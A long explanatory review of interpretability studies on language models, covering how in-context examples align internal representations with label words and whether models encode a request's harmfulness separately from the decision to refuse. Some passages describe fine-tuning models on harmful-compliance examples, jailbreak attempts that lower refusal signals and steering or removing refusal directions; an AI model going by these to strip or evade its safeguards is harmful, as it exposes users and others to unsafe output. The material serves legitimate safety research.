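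Rotating all four points by 90 degrees anticlockwise moves the positive reviews to (−1, 3) and (1, 3) and the negative ones to (−1, −3) and (1, −3). Now every answer is correct. The distances between the points have not changed, so a probe or a silhouette score would give the same result before and after.

A turn of 19 degrees would have been enough, even though the cosine between a − b and the line joining the centroids would then be only 0.33. The tighter the clusters and the farther apart they are, the less closely the two directions need to align.

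Each block adds to a running total rather than literally rotating the activations. A later block could get the same effect as a rotation by adding (0, 4) to the positive reviews and (0, −4) to the negative ones. It can do this only if its output depends on the category, either through the first coordinate or through information from other tokens.

Even with perfect rotation, the model answers wrongly if another token scores higher than the labels. If every review has a third coordinate of 10 and the line break's unembedding vector is (0, 0, 1), the line break scores 10 on every review, while the higher-scoring label scores 3. The model then always starts a new line, so its accuracy is zero, although a probe still separates the reviews perfectly.

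Output alignment (unrelated to AI alignment) is how closely the direction that separates the categories matches the directions the unembedding uses to compute logits. Yang and colleagues call this match "directional alignment" and use "output alignment" to mean the accuracy of the logit lens at a given layer.

### Separability first, alignment later

Yang and colleagues measured both properties at every layer of seven models (three sizes of Llama 2, two of Llama 3 and two of Gemma). In three of their datasets, the model classifies film reviews by sentiment (SST-2), sentences as subjective or objective (SUBJ), or questions by the type of thing they ask about (TREC). In the other three (SNLI, RTE and CB), it judges whether one sentence follows from another. The standard prompt contained eight randomly chosen examples.

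The estimates of alignment included the largest cosine between a − b and either of the first two principal components, the share of variance along a − b, and the difference in means along a − b divided by the within-class spread.

In Llama2-70B, the probe's accuracy rises quickly in the early layers while the alignment measures stay low. Then the accuracy levels off and all the alignment measures rise together. Effective dimension increases at first and falls once alignment improves, which suggests that variance is concentrating in fewer directions. With zero-shot prompts, effective dimension keeps rising and alignment improves much less. The other six models show similar patterns.

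Increasing the number of examples from 4 to 24 also barely changed separability but steadily improved alignment and accuracy. Choosing examples that resembled the text had the same effect.

Part of this result is true by definition. At the last layer, the logit lens's accuracy is the model's accuracy, so the two must rise together. And if examples barely change separability, any large gain must come from alignment or from the answer outscoring other tokens. The empirical findings are that separability changes so little and that it comes first. A zero-shot model therefore represents a category that a probe can detect but that barely shows in the model's next token.

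### When the label words appear

Yang and colleagues applied the unembedding to the leading principal components at each layer to find out what these main directions of variation represent. For SST-2 in Llama2-70B, this gave only irrelevant tokens at layer 20, but at layer 21 "negative" was the second most probable token. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so the absence of "positive" doesn't mean the model favoured a negative answer.

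The layer at which this change happens depends on the dataset. In the same 80-layer model, the label "location" appears at layer 19 for TREC, but "objective" appears only at layer 52 for SUBJ. Averaging over six datasets may therefore make the transition look more gradual than it is in any one of them, and averaging over prompts can have the same effect.

In a variant of the experiment, the researchers separated the meaning of a category from the word for it by replacing the labels in the examples with symbols. The correct answer for SNLI became "@", "#" or "!" instead of "true", "maybe" or "false". Accuracy was lower than with ordinary labels. "False" appeared among the decoded tokens at layer 24, though it was no longer a valid answer. The symbols first appeared at layer 45 and competed with the ordinary label words through the remaining layers. For SST-2, "positive" appeared at layer 25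 and "@" at layer 41. So the model seems to arrive at a familiar description of the text well before the token it has to output, and with ordinary labels the two are hard to tell apart.

After the transition, most layers keep the directions that decode to label words and remove unrelated ones. Yang and colleagues imitated this by keeping only the ten leading components of the activations and applying the unembedding to the result. Accuracy rose by more than 10% in some layers soon after the transition. On TREC, keeping only one or two components lowered accuracy at every layer, which makes sense because TREC has six labels, and six centroids can differ along as many as five directions. In the last few layers, however, label directions weaken, unrelated ones return, and the accuracy of the logit lens drops slightly.

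### Previous-token heads and induction heads

Attention heads must bring the information to the last token, and two types have attracted particular interest. A previous-token head attends from each position to the token immediately before it. An induction head attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. If the text so far is "A B … A", it attends to B and makes B more likely to come next.

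Previous-token heads and induction heads can work as a pair. When token A appears again, an induction head attends to B, the token that followed A earlier. It can find B only if B's activation contains the information that A came before it, and a previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies that information. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) studied this mechanism in small models and proposed it as the main source of in-context learning.

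The sentiment prompt ends with a colon, and the corresponding colon in each example precedes a label. An induction head at the last colon therefore attends to those labels. A previous-token head there attends to "Sentiment".

Yang and colleagues scored every attention head by how much it attended from each token to the previous one, and separately by how much it attended from the last token to the example labels. They then set the outputs of the top 10% of heads on each score to zero. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen other heads.

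| Model | All heads intact | Without previous-token heads | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 80.57% | 33.11% | 2.50% | 79.13% |
| Llama3-70B | 81.09% | 26.89% | 0.92% | 77.89% |
| Llama2-13B | 74.79% | 23.19% | 1.16% | 73.49% |
| Llama3-8B | 76.20% | 31.49% | 0.00% | 47.86% |
| Llama2-7B | 75.13% | 10.59% | 0.70% | 48.15% |
| Gemma-7B | 79.06% | 25.60% | 5.66% | 40.82% |
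| Gemma-2B | 66.16% | 16.24% | 1.20% | 36.48% |

Removing previous-token heads substantially lowered separability, while removing induction heads left it mostly intact but severely reduced alignment. The researchers conclude that previous-token heads build the separation by passing along the content of the text, and that induction heads then align it with the labels.

The random control supports this well in the three largest models, where removing random heads lowers performance by at most about three percentage points. In the four smaller models it lowers performance by 27 to 38 points, so general damage may account for a good part of the loss from removing previous-token heads. Removing induction heads still does far more harm than removing random ones in every model.

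With zero-shot prompts, ablating previous-token heads again damaged separability, but ablating induction heads had almost no effect on separability or alignment. Previous-token heads therefore seem to help the model read text in general, whereas induction heads matter only when the prompt contains examples.

### How accuracy can fall below chance

Guessing at random among the permitted labels would score about 39% on average across the six datasets. Llama2-70B scores lower than that without its previous-token heads, and far lower without its induction heads. It can score below chance because it chooses from its entire vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a token that isn't a label, like the line break in the example, can be its top choice every time.

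Learning a task from examples thus involves identifying which tokens count as answers and which answer fits. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads that contribute to each. They measured how much of each head's output lies in the subspace spanned by the labels' unembedding vectors. Heads with a high score help the model recognise the set of labels. To find heads that favour the correct label, they measured how closely the part of each head's output within that subspace aligns with the direction from the wrong labels to the correct one.

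Induction heads mostly belong with the heads that recognise the label set. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked at roughly the top 20% for recognising labels but only at the top 50% for picking the correct one, which is no better than randomly chosen heads. This explains the collapse to 2.50%, because without these heads the model probably stops producing labels rather than producing wrong ones.

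There is evidence that induction heads matter less than this. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function-vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with correct labels for a task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled labels, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Removing these heads greatly reduced accuracy. Removing induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads, at least in models with more than a billion parameters.

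The two studies define induction heads differently. Yin and Steinhardt repeated sequences of random tokens and looked for heads that attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. In the experiment behind the table, any head that attended strongly to example labels counted, whether or not it copied repeated text in general. This looser definition may include many function-vector heads, since the scores for the two types of head correlate. Yin and Steinhardt also replaced outputs with their average, which usually disturbs a model less than replacing them with zero. The table is therefore good evidence that the model needs heads that attend to the example labels, but weaker evidence that those heads work by induction.

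Yang and colleagues found similar evidence in a test where the model had no label to copy. They asked for a famous person's profession after four examples, none of which had that profession as its label. Llama2-70B scored 57.78% on the 90 test names, 37.78% without induction heads and 1.11% without previous-token heads. Removing induction heads usually lowers accuracy more than removing previous-token heads, and it still did in Llama3-8B, which scored 6.67% without induction heads and 15.56% without previous-token heads. Induction heads evidently contribute something even when they cannot copy the answer, perhaps by indicating that it should be a profession.

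### Replacing the examples with one vector

If the examples in a prompt mainly tell the model which labels to use, a single vector, called a task vector, might produce much of their effect. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how to extract one from the activation at the last token of a prompt with examples. Adding the vector to the activation for a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task, though the paper describes the mechanism as still poorly understood.

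Yang and colleagues built task vectors from induction heads by averaging each head's output at the last token over 50 prompts with examples, then summing the averages. Adding the sum at layer 30 of Llama2-70B considerably improved zero-shot accuracy. Their explanation is that these outputs point along the labels' unembedding vectors, so adding them aligns the hidden state more closely with those vectors.

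Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, tried an even simpler version on Llama-3-8B. They computed the average difference c between activations with and without examples, and combined it with the zero-shot activation q of each text. If t is a token's unembedding vector, the token's score is

t·q + λ(t·c)

where λ sets the strength of c. On SST-2, this reached about 86%, compared with about 95% for the full prompt. The 86% is the best result over many combinations of layers and strengths, so it is probably somewhat optimistic.

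By the formula, the score of "positive" minus that of "negative" is (a − b)·q + λ(a − b)·c. The second term is the same for every review, so it can correct a constant bias towards one label, but only q can distinguish good reviews from bad ones. At the best layer, the zero-shot activations must therefore already differ along a − b in the right way for most reviews, and c mainly raises both labels' scores above those of the rest of the vocabulary.

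This qualifies the claim that zero-shot activations are separated in the wrong direction. For sentiment in Llama-3-8B, much of the problem seems to be competition from other tokens. Other tasks may need a larger change in direction. The same method was much less accurate on TREC and AG-News, a dataset of news articles on four topics, although the full prompt was also less accurate there.

A task vector's effect may also depend on the layer where it is added. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) trained task vectors instead of extracting them. When a vector was added at an early layer, later layers rotated it towards directions relevant to the task, whereas vectors added at late layers mostly changed in length.

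### Do the two phases replicate?

Choraria and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer comparison on Llama-3-8B, using SST-2, TREC and AG-News. They measured separability with logistic regression, and alignment with the cosine between each activation and the unembedding vector of the correct label. On all three datasets, separability peaked in the early to middle layers, and the cosine rose sharply only in the final layers.

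The original study had already covered this model and two of the datasets, so the replication mostly confirms that another team finds the same order with a simpler measure of alignment. However, this measure, the cosine with the correct label, also rises when an activation moves equally towards "positive" and "negative", so a higher value does not necessarily mean that the model favours the correct one.

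Separability can also decline in the later layers. *StateSwap* (2026) compared different framings of multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B. At the token it examined, the framings were most separable in the middle layers and less so towards the end. The later layers may preserve a framing less than a label because the framing is not itself an answer.

### From the subject of a question to the letter of its answer

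In a sentiment task, the category of the text and the correct answer have the same name. In multiple-choice questions they differ, because the answer to a physics question can be A, B, C or D. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) used 9,181 such questions on 57 subjects from the MMLU benchmark. They recorded the last token's activation at each layer of models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families.

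They grouped the activations without using labels. Their method estimates how densely points are packed around each activation, treats each density peak as a cluster, and merges peaks that are not statistically distinct. They compared the clusters with the subjects or the answer letters using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree no more than by chance.

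| Model | Match with subjects, five examples, best early layer | Match with answers, five examples, later layers | Match with answers, fine-tuned, later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | about 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.2 |

With five examples in the prompt, the clusters in early layers closely match the subjects. At layer 4 of Llama3-8B, 75 of the 77 clusters draw more than 80% of their points from one subject, and related subjects, such as physics and chemistry, lie near each other. Around the middle of the network, the number of clusters falls from 60–70 to 10–20. After that, the clusters no longer match the subjects, and in some models they match the answer letters.

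The examples may cause some of the grouping by subject. Without them, the index stays below 0.27. Doimo and colleagues took the examples from a set with only five questions per subject. If each prompt takes its examples from its own subject, as is usual for this benchmark, all five-example prompts on physics contain the same five questions. The activations for these prompts could cluster for that reason alone, even if the model had not identified the subject of the final question.

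Fine-tuning on sample questions has a different effect from putting examples in the prompt. Doimo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models no examples in the prompt, and the clusters in the early layers mixed many subjects. In the second half of the network, four or five large clusters formed, and in most of them one answer letter predominated. Fine-tuning also changed the activations most in the second half, which is partly expected because changes in early layers carry forward and later changes add to them.

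In the smaller models, prompting and fine-tuning led to similar accuracy, but only fine-tuning produced clear clusters by answer. A model can therefore answer well without such clusters. The unembedding produces the correct answer as long as the activation is on the correct side of a flat boundary, and activations close to that boundary can form one continuous cloud. Doimo and colleagues suggest that distinct clusters appear when the model is more confident and the activations move away from the boundary. Llama3-70B, the most accurate model in the table, forms answer clusters even with only examples in the prompt and without fine-tuning.

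### Answers longer than one token

All of these results come from tasks with one-token answers, mostly from a short list. Yang and colleagues warn that their framework may not extend to free text or to labels of several tokens, and Choraria and colleagues note a similar limit. The bound on accuracy needs one unembedding vector for each possible answer. A refusal can begin with "I", "Sorry" or many other tokens, and a helpful reply can also begin with "I", so no single difference between two unembedding vectors represents refusing as opposed to complying.

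## Do models represent harm in a request separately from the decision to refuse?

A refusal can begin with many different tokens, so researchers usually study it through activations. The standard method compares activations for harmful requests that the model refuses with those for harmless requests that it accepts. This comparison cannot distinguish a representation of harm from one of refusal, because harm and refusal always occur together in these examples.

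Zheng and colleagues (2024) made early principal component plots of such prompts in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. Zhao and colleagues point out that researchers often assumed that activations at the last prompt token group by harmfulness. The plots couldn't confirm this, so Zhao and colleagues collected the exceptions, harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

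### Four kinds of request

They tested the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. At each layer, they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests to get one centroid, μ_RH, and those of accepted harmless requests to get another, μ_AH. Each exception then received the score

s(h) = cos(h, μ_RH) − cos(h, μ_AH)

which is positive if its activation h points more towards the refused harmful requests. If activations follow harm, accepted harmful requests should score above zero, and refused harmless ones, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", should score below it. If activations follow refusal, both signs should flip.

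The signs flipped between tokens. The average scores followed harm at the last instruction token in all three models, but followed refusal at the last prompt token. The split is therefore mainly between token positions rather than layers, since one layer can group activations by harm at the end of the request and by refusal a few tokens later. Zhao and colleagues also tried the tokens in between and a couple before the end of the request, but both kinds of exception followed harm in every model only at the last instruction token.

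Activations at the last prompt token inevitably group by refusal to some extent. The model produces the reply's first token from them, so by the last layers they have to differ between prompts it will refuse and prompts it will answer.

The grouping by harm needs more caution, because the accepted harmful requests differed between the two token positions. For the last instruction token, Zhao and colleagues counted a harmful request as accepted if the model complied without the template's closing tokens. Omitting those tokens makes refusals rarer. With the full template, the models refused almost everything in two of the three harmful datasets, so the accepted requests had to come mostly from the third, Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of unsafe request.

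A later experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. It used the full template throughout, averaged the score at the last instruction token over all layers, and counted how many exceptions fell on the side that matches their harmfulness.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, full template | Refused without closing tokens | Refused harmless requests that score as harmless | Accepted harmful requests that score as harmful |
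|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 85.3% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.0% | 58.9% | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 98.0% | 81.3% | 91.6% | 54.6% |

The evidence that models represent harm separately from refusal is good for harmless requests that a model refuses. For harmful requests that a model accepts, it is good only in Llama 2. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, more than 40% of these requests also look harmless at the last instruction token. The model may have accepted them because its activations contained no clear sign of harm, in which case its representation of harm matched its decision.

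Phrasing may also contribute. The refused harmless requests are questions from the XSTest suite, as are some of the accepted ones, while the harmful examples printed in the paper are mostly commands. Activations at the last instruction token could therefore group partly by whether the request is a question or a command, though this would not explain why the same sort of question falls on the opposite side at the last prompt token.

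### Differences by depth

At the last prompt token, the exceptions in Llama 3 and Qwen2 move in early layers to the side that matches the model's response. In Llama 2, a strong refusal signal appears only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 needs more layers because it is less capable, but they did not test this, and the models also differ in their training data and templates.

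At the last instruction token, the scores track whether the request is harmful in all layers, including the earliest ones. Attention has combined little information in those early layers, so vocabulary and punctuation probably account for part of the grouping there.

The researchers also steered the models on harmless requests by adding one of two directions, each a difference in means. The harmfulness direction runs from the mean for harmless requests to the mean for harmful ones, at the last instruction token. The refusal direction runs from the mean for accepted requests to the mean for refused ones, at the last prompt token. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where the model refused 94% of the harmless requests, and the refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where it refused all of them. This order is consistent with the model representing harm before it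 decides to refuse, but a gap of two layers in one model is weak evidence. The harmfulness direction also worked best at layer 9 in Llama 2, and at around layer 13 in Qwen2. In both models it caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did.

### Two directions, or one contrast at two tokens?

The harmfulness and refusal directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the two directions cause refusals in different ways. However, they computed both by contrasting harmful requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it accepted. Harm and refusal always coincide in these prompts, and the directions differ only in the token used to compute them. The cosine similarity therefore measures how much one contrast changes between two tokens, and it might be just as low for a contrast between chemistry and cooking prompts.

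In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the similarity between harm and refusal directions depends heavily on the token positions they are taken from. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports a cosine of 0.98 when both directions come from the instruction token, but warns that they are nearly the same by construction. The cosine is 0.16 between the harm direction at that token and a refusal direction from a later token.

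It is also hard to say which cosine would count as low, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how many directions the activations vary along. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, well below 0.1. But activations at the template token before the reply vary along few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measured an effective dimension of 9 to 15 there in four models, compared with more than 33 at tokens within the text in the three models with a reported comparison. At the template token, the cosine between unrelated directions can therefore reach 0.4 or 0.5 by chance.

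The average also hides differences between layers. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine similarity between them peaked around layer 12 and fell through layers 20 to 28. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network and rose at the end. Across five model families, the separation at the prompt was cleanest in Llama and Gemma and less clean in Mistral and Qwen.

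Chua and colleagues also compared the two directions at a single position, using activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the reply. In this comparison, the harmfulness direction runs from ordinary replies to harmful ones, and the refusal direction runs from harmful replies to refusals. At layer 27, the cosine similarity between the directions was 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen.

A positive cosine means that moving from a harmful reply to a refusal also means moving further along the harmfulness direction. Refusals therefore score higher on "harmfulness" than harmful replies do, although a refusal contains nothing harmful. At least in the reply, that direction seems to respond partly to refusing or to safety as a topic, and more so in Qwen than in Llama.

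### Asking whether a request is harmful

Steering gives better evidence than the cosine. After each request, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the normal answer is "No", which is also a typical way to start a refusal. Adding a vector that makes the request look harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", while adding one that only promotes refusing should leave it at "No".

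In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests changed answers from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama 3 gave similar results with a slightly different question.

The result for the refusal direction is ambiguous because the direction might either leave the model's assessment of harm unchanged or change it while also making "No" more likely. Subtracting the direction from the model's activations on harmless requests tended to make it answer "Certainly", so the direction may control agreeing and declining in general.

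The result for the harmfulness direction is harder to explain away, especially in Llama 3, where the same direction makes the model refuse ordinary harmless requests and answer "Certainly" to the question about harm. A vector that only promoted refusal or only promoted agreement would not have both effects. The argument is weaker for Qwen2, where the harmfulness direction caused fewer refusals.

Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to all input tokens, including the template's closing ones. This limits the comparison because the experiment varied the direction and the tokens together. The refusal direction had almost no effect when added only to the earlier tokens, which fits their view that refusal depends on the closing tokens.

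Attempts to replicate this have given mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson steered along a harm direction and changed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. A stricter test on Llama used vectors of matched length and compared the harm direction with random ones. In that test, steering along the harm direction changed no answers, though it moved them slightly towards "safe".

### One kind of harm or many?

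A single harmfulness direction might be an average over several concepts, such as violence, fraud and hate. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for different risk categories. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for the other categories. The refusal directions were more similar, with an average cosine of 0.89 for the same comparison.

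To interpret these numbers, suppose each direction is the sum of a common part c and a part s specific to the category. If the specific parts are equally long and perpendicular to c and to one another, the cosine between two categories is

‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖s‖²)

A cosine of 0.6 then means that the shared component accounts for 60% of the squared length, and a cosine of 0.89 means that it accounts for 89%. Harmfulness would have substantial shared and specific components. The shared component need not be harm itself, since it includes anything else that distinguishes the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

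Steering also suggests a mixture. For requests involving hate, harassment or violence, subtracting that category's direction changed the answer to the question about harm to "No" in 100% of cases. The rate was also 100% for adult content, but only 32% for political campaigning, and it averaged 52% across all categories.

A narrow choice of examples can make a model seem insensitive to harm. On a separate moderation dataset, Qwen2's harmfulness score flagged only 21.5% of sexual content. After Zhao and colleagues added a few dozen such examples to the harmful centroid, it flagged 94.1%. They don't report the false alarm rate for this test, which may also have risen.

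Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) divided harm more finely in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one for each subcategory of harm, such as employment scams or weapons. In nearly every layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 probe vectors. This suggests that the subcategories have much in common, which partly answers the objection.

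However, the design favours that result. Each probe had only ten harmful prompts, and all 55 probes used the same ten safe prompts as their baseline. Any peculiarity of those safe prompts, such as their style, would help every probe tell harmful from safe and would push the vectors towards the same direction. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on test data from the same source but only 65% on a new mixture of harmful requests and school mathematics problems.

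Shah and colleagues then removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were still accurate, so the researchers infer that each subcategory has further structure. But with so few prompts and thousands of coordinates, many unrelated directions can separate the sets, so the new probes may not have found another aspect of harm.

In contrast, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models*, report that one direction at the best layer separates safe from unsafe text. They tested domains from law to social media and 16 languages other than English. This breadth is evidence for a common component, but it doesn't rule out subconcepts, because a flat boundary has exactly one perpendicular direction however varied the texts on either side are.

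### Is refusal linear, and does it have only one direction?

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal is nonlinear. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through six small models from the Llama, Qwen and Bloom families and reduced the activations at the last token with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. To score how well the two categories separated in the reduced data, they rescaled each coordinate to a standard deviation of one half, subtracted the average distance between categories from the average distance within them, and divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. The score is 0 when the categories overlap completely and about −1 when they form two tight, distant clusters.

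| Model | PCA, best layer | t-SNE, best layer | UMAP, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 (24 of 28) | −0.60 (11) | −0.80 (15) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | −0.44 (4 of 28) | −0.71 (2) | −0.89 (18) |
| Bloom-3B | −0.40 (6 of 30) | −0.63 (28) | −0.66 (25) |

t-SNE and UMAP could score better than PCA even if the categories were linearly separable, so their better scores don't establish Hildebrandt and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is nonlinear. Suppose the first principal component splits the categories perfectly, with every harmful prompt at one value and every harmless prompt at another. Projections onto different components are uncorrelated, so both categories must have the same average on the second component. If the second component follows a normal distribution, the score for a two-dimensional plot is only about −0.45, close to the values in the PCA column. UMAP doesn't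 require its axes to be uncorrelated, so it can separate the clusters along both.

The best layer in Qwen2-1.5B also changes from 2 to 18 depending on the method, so these scores provide little evidence about depth. A better test of nonlinearity would compare linear and nonlinear probes on the original activations, using new prompts. Even a convincing nonlinear boundary could reflect either harm or refusal, because the study includes no harmless requests that were refused or harmful requests that were accepted.

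A stronger objection is that more than one direction can produce refusals. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of refusal directions. Each cone contains all the positively weighted combinations of a few basic directions, and any direction inside it can control refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to unsafe requests, to questions missing essential details, and to tasks beyond the model's abilities. For each kind, they computed a direction by subtracting the model's mean activations on harmless prompts from its mean activations on prompts of that kind. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals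 were more similar to one another, which may be why Zhao and colleagues found a similarity as high as 0.89 among categories that were all harmful.

The 11 vectors point in different directions, but adding any of them had much the same effect. As the strength rose, the model refused more harmful requests and also more harmless ones, with a similar trade-off for each vector. The vectors differed in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for clarification. So one direction may be enough to control whether a model refuses, even if it doesn't describe every difference between refusals.

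Both objections are compatible with a separation between harm and refusal, since harm and refusal could each occupy several dimensions and still be distinct. But the objections affect how to test for that separation, because a low cosine similarity between one harmfulness direction and one refusal direction does not rule out overlap between other harmfulness and refusal directions.

### Danger or phrasing?

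A direction can also follow the register of a prompt, meaning the form in which it is put, instead of its danger. Many harmful test prompts are commands to write a guide or a plan, while harmless prompts are often more varied. Suppose a share p of the harmful prompts and a share q of the harmless ones are commands, r is the average difference between commands and other forms, and harm itself adds the vector g. The difference in means is then

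δ = g + (p − q)r

If 90% of the harmful prompts but only 50% of the harmless ones are commands, this gives g + 0.4r. If r were five times as long as g, register would contribute twice as much to the direction as harm does.

A researcher can separate the two by writing each dangerous and each safe topic both as a command and as a plain statement. Comparing only prompts with the same form then makes p equal to q, so the second term becomes zero. The four-way design doesn't do this, because it sorts prompts by harm and response without controlling their phrasing.

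Alarming words make refusal more likely, but Qwen2.5-1.5B does not need them to refuse. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that the model refused 100% of harmful requests without alarming words, 59% of harmless requests with them, and 8% of harmless requests without them. This doesn't settle the question of register, because commands and statements may differ in ways other than vocabulary.

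The inverted question provides some further evidence against a purely stylistic explanation. If the vector only made a request look more like a command, there would be no obvious reason for the model to answer that the request could cause harm. The harmfulness direction may still contain both a style component and a harm component, with only one of them producing the effect.

### Training that changes refusal more than harm

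If models represent harm and refusal separately, training might change one and leave the other mostly intact. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score at the last instruction token barely changed.

This is less surprising given that the training adjusted the model only to make compliant replies more likely, which did not directly reward changing how the activations represent the request. Still, the model could have learned to comply by representing harmful requests as harmless, and by this measure it did not.

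The fine-tuned models accepted both the harmful and the harmless requests, but their activations at the last prompt token still differed between the two. When the researchers added this difference as a direction at middle layers, it caused refusals. This complicates the claim that activations at this token follow refusal alone, since they carried a difference that could cause refusal even when the models accepted the harmful requests.

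Attempts to bypass a model's safeguards can also separate the harm signal from the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues found that some attempts lower the refusal score while the harmfulness score stays high, and others can lower both. Chua and colleagues observed that a signal of harm often returns while the model writes its reply, even if it was missing at the prompt.

Chua and colleagues used this observation to train models so that harmful requests activate both directions together. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate across four kinds of attack fell from 43% to 9%, compared with 16% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Wrong refusals on XSTest questions fell from 11% to 3.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised them to 24%. The new method also penalised changes to the model's answers on harmless requests, which may explain much of the difference in wrong refusals. The results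 are consistent with two signals that training can link, but they do not isolate the effect of linking them.

OLMo-3-7B's developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, so researchers can compare when representations of harm and refusal arise. Reblitz-Richardson computed directions that separate moral from neutral text and found that they had settled by the end of pretraining, before the model learned to act as a chatbot. These directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the corresponding directions after chat training. For the refusal direction, the similarity with the direction computed from the same contrast before chat training was only 0.16. Chat training therefore seems to create most of the refusal direction but mainly rotate existing moral directions. The moral directions concern right and wrong in general, so they are only a rough stand-in for harm.

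### How much of refusal depends on harm?

Two representations can be separate even if one influences the other. To measure that influence, Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests that call for opposite moral judgements and copied part of the activation from one request into the model's run on the other. The measure is how far this moves the activation along the refusal direction, as a fraction of how far copying the full difference between the two activations moves it. The same procedure with a moral-judgement direction provides a comparison.

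| Model | Effect on refusal of copying only the harm direction | Effect on refusal of copying a wider set of moral directions | Effect on judgement of copying the wider set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

In OLMo, the harm direction accounts for about a third of the effect on refusal. The wider set of moral directions adds nothing to that share, although it has a large effect on judgement, so roughly two-thirds of the effect on refusal remains unexplained. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model responds to harm and not to broader moral content. In Llama, refusal responds to broad moral content about as much as judgement does.

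The OLMo result is based on 42 pairs of requests. Its refusal value of 0.24 has a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.41. This is below the judgement value of 0.66, but Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for the difference between the two values. The model also refuses few of the harmful requests, about 17% even at the highest severity. The table therefore shows movement along a direction associated with refusal, not changes in how often the model refuses.

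No single attention head seems to carry the information to the template token where OLMo's refusal signal forms. The most influential head accounts for 11.7% of the effect, and it takes 67 heads to account for 80% of it. Feed-forward blocks contribute 38% of what the layers write at that token.

Reblitz-Richardson also removed the refusal direction and tested whether the models could still judge moral questions. OLMo's accuracy hardly changed, falling from 75% to 73%. Llama's fell from 75% to 60%, but stayed at 75% when random directions were removed instead. So in Llama, refusal and moral judgement partly rely on the same direction.

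## Do early layers describe the text read and later layers the text to come?

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, activations switched from reflecting whether the prompt was harmful to reflecting whether the model refused, mainly between tokens. A popular picture of language models places the change from text to response between layers instead, with early layers encoding the text, middle layers working out its meaning, and late layers preparing the next words. Emotions and languages can test this picture because a prompt and its reply can differ in both. A cheerful message may call for a worried reply, and a user may ask a question in Korean but want the answer in English.

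### How Anthropic made its emotion vectors

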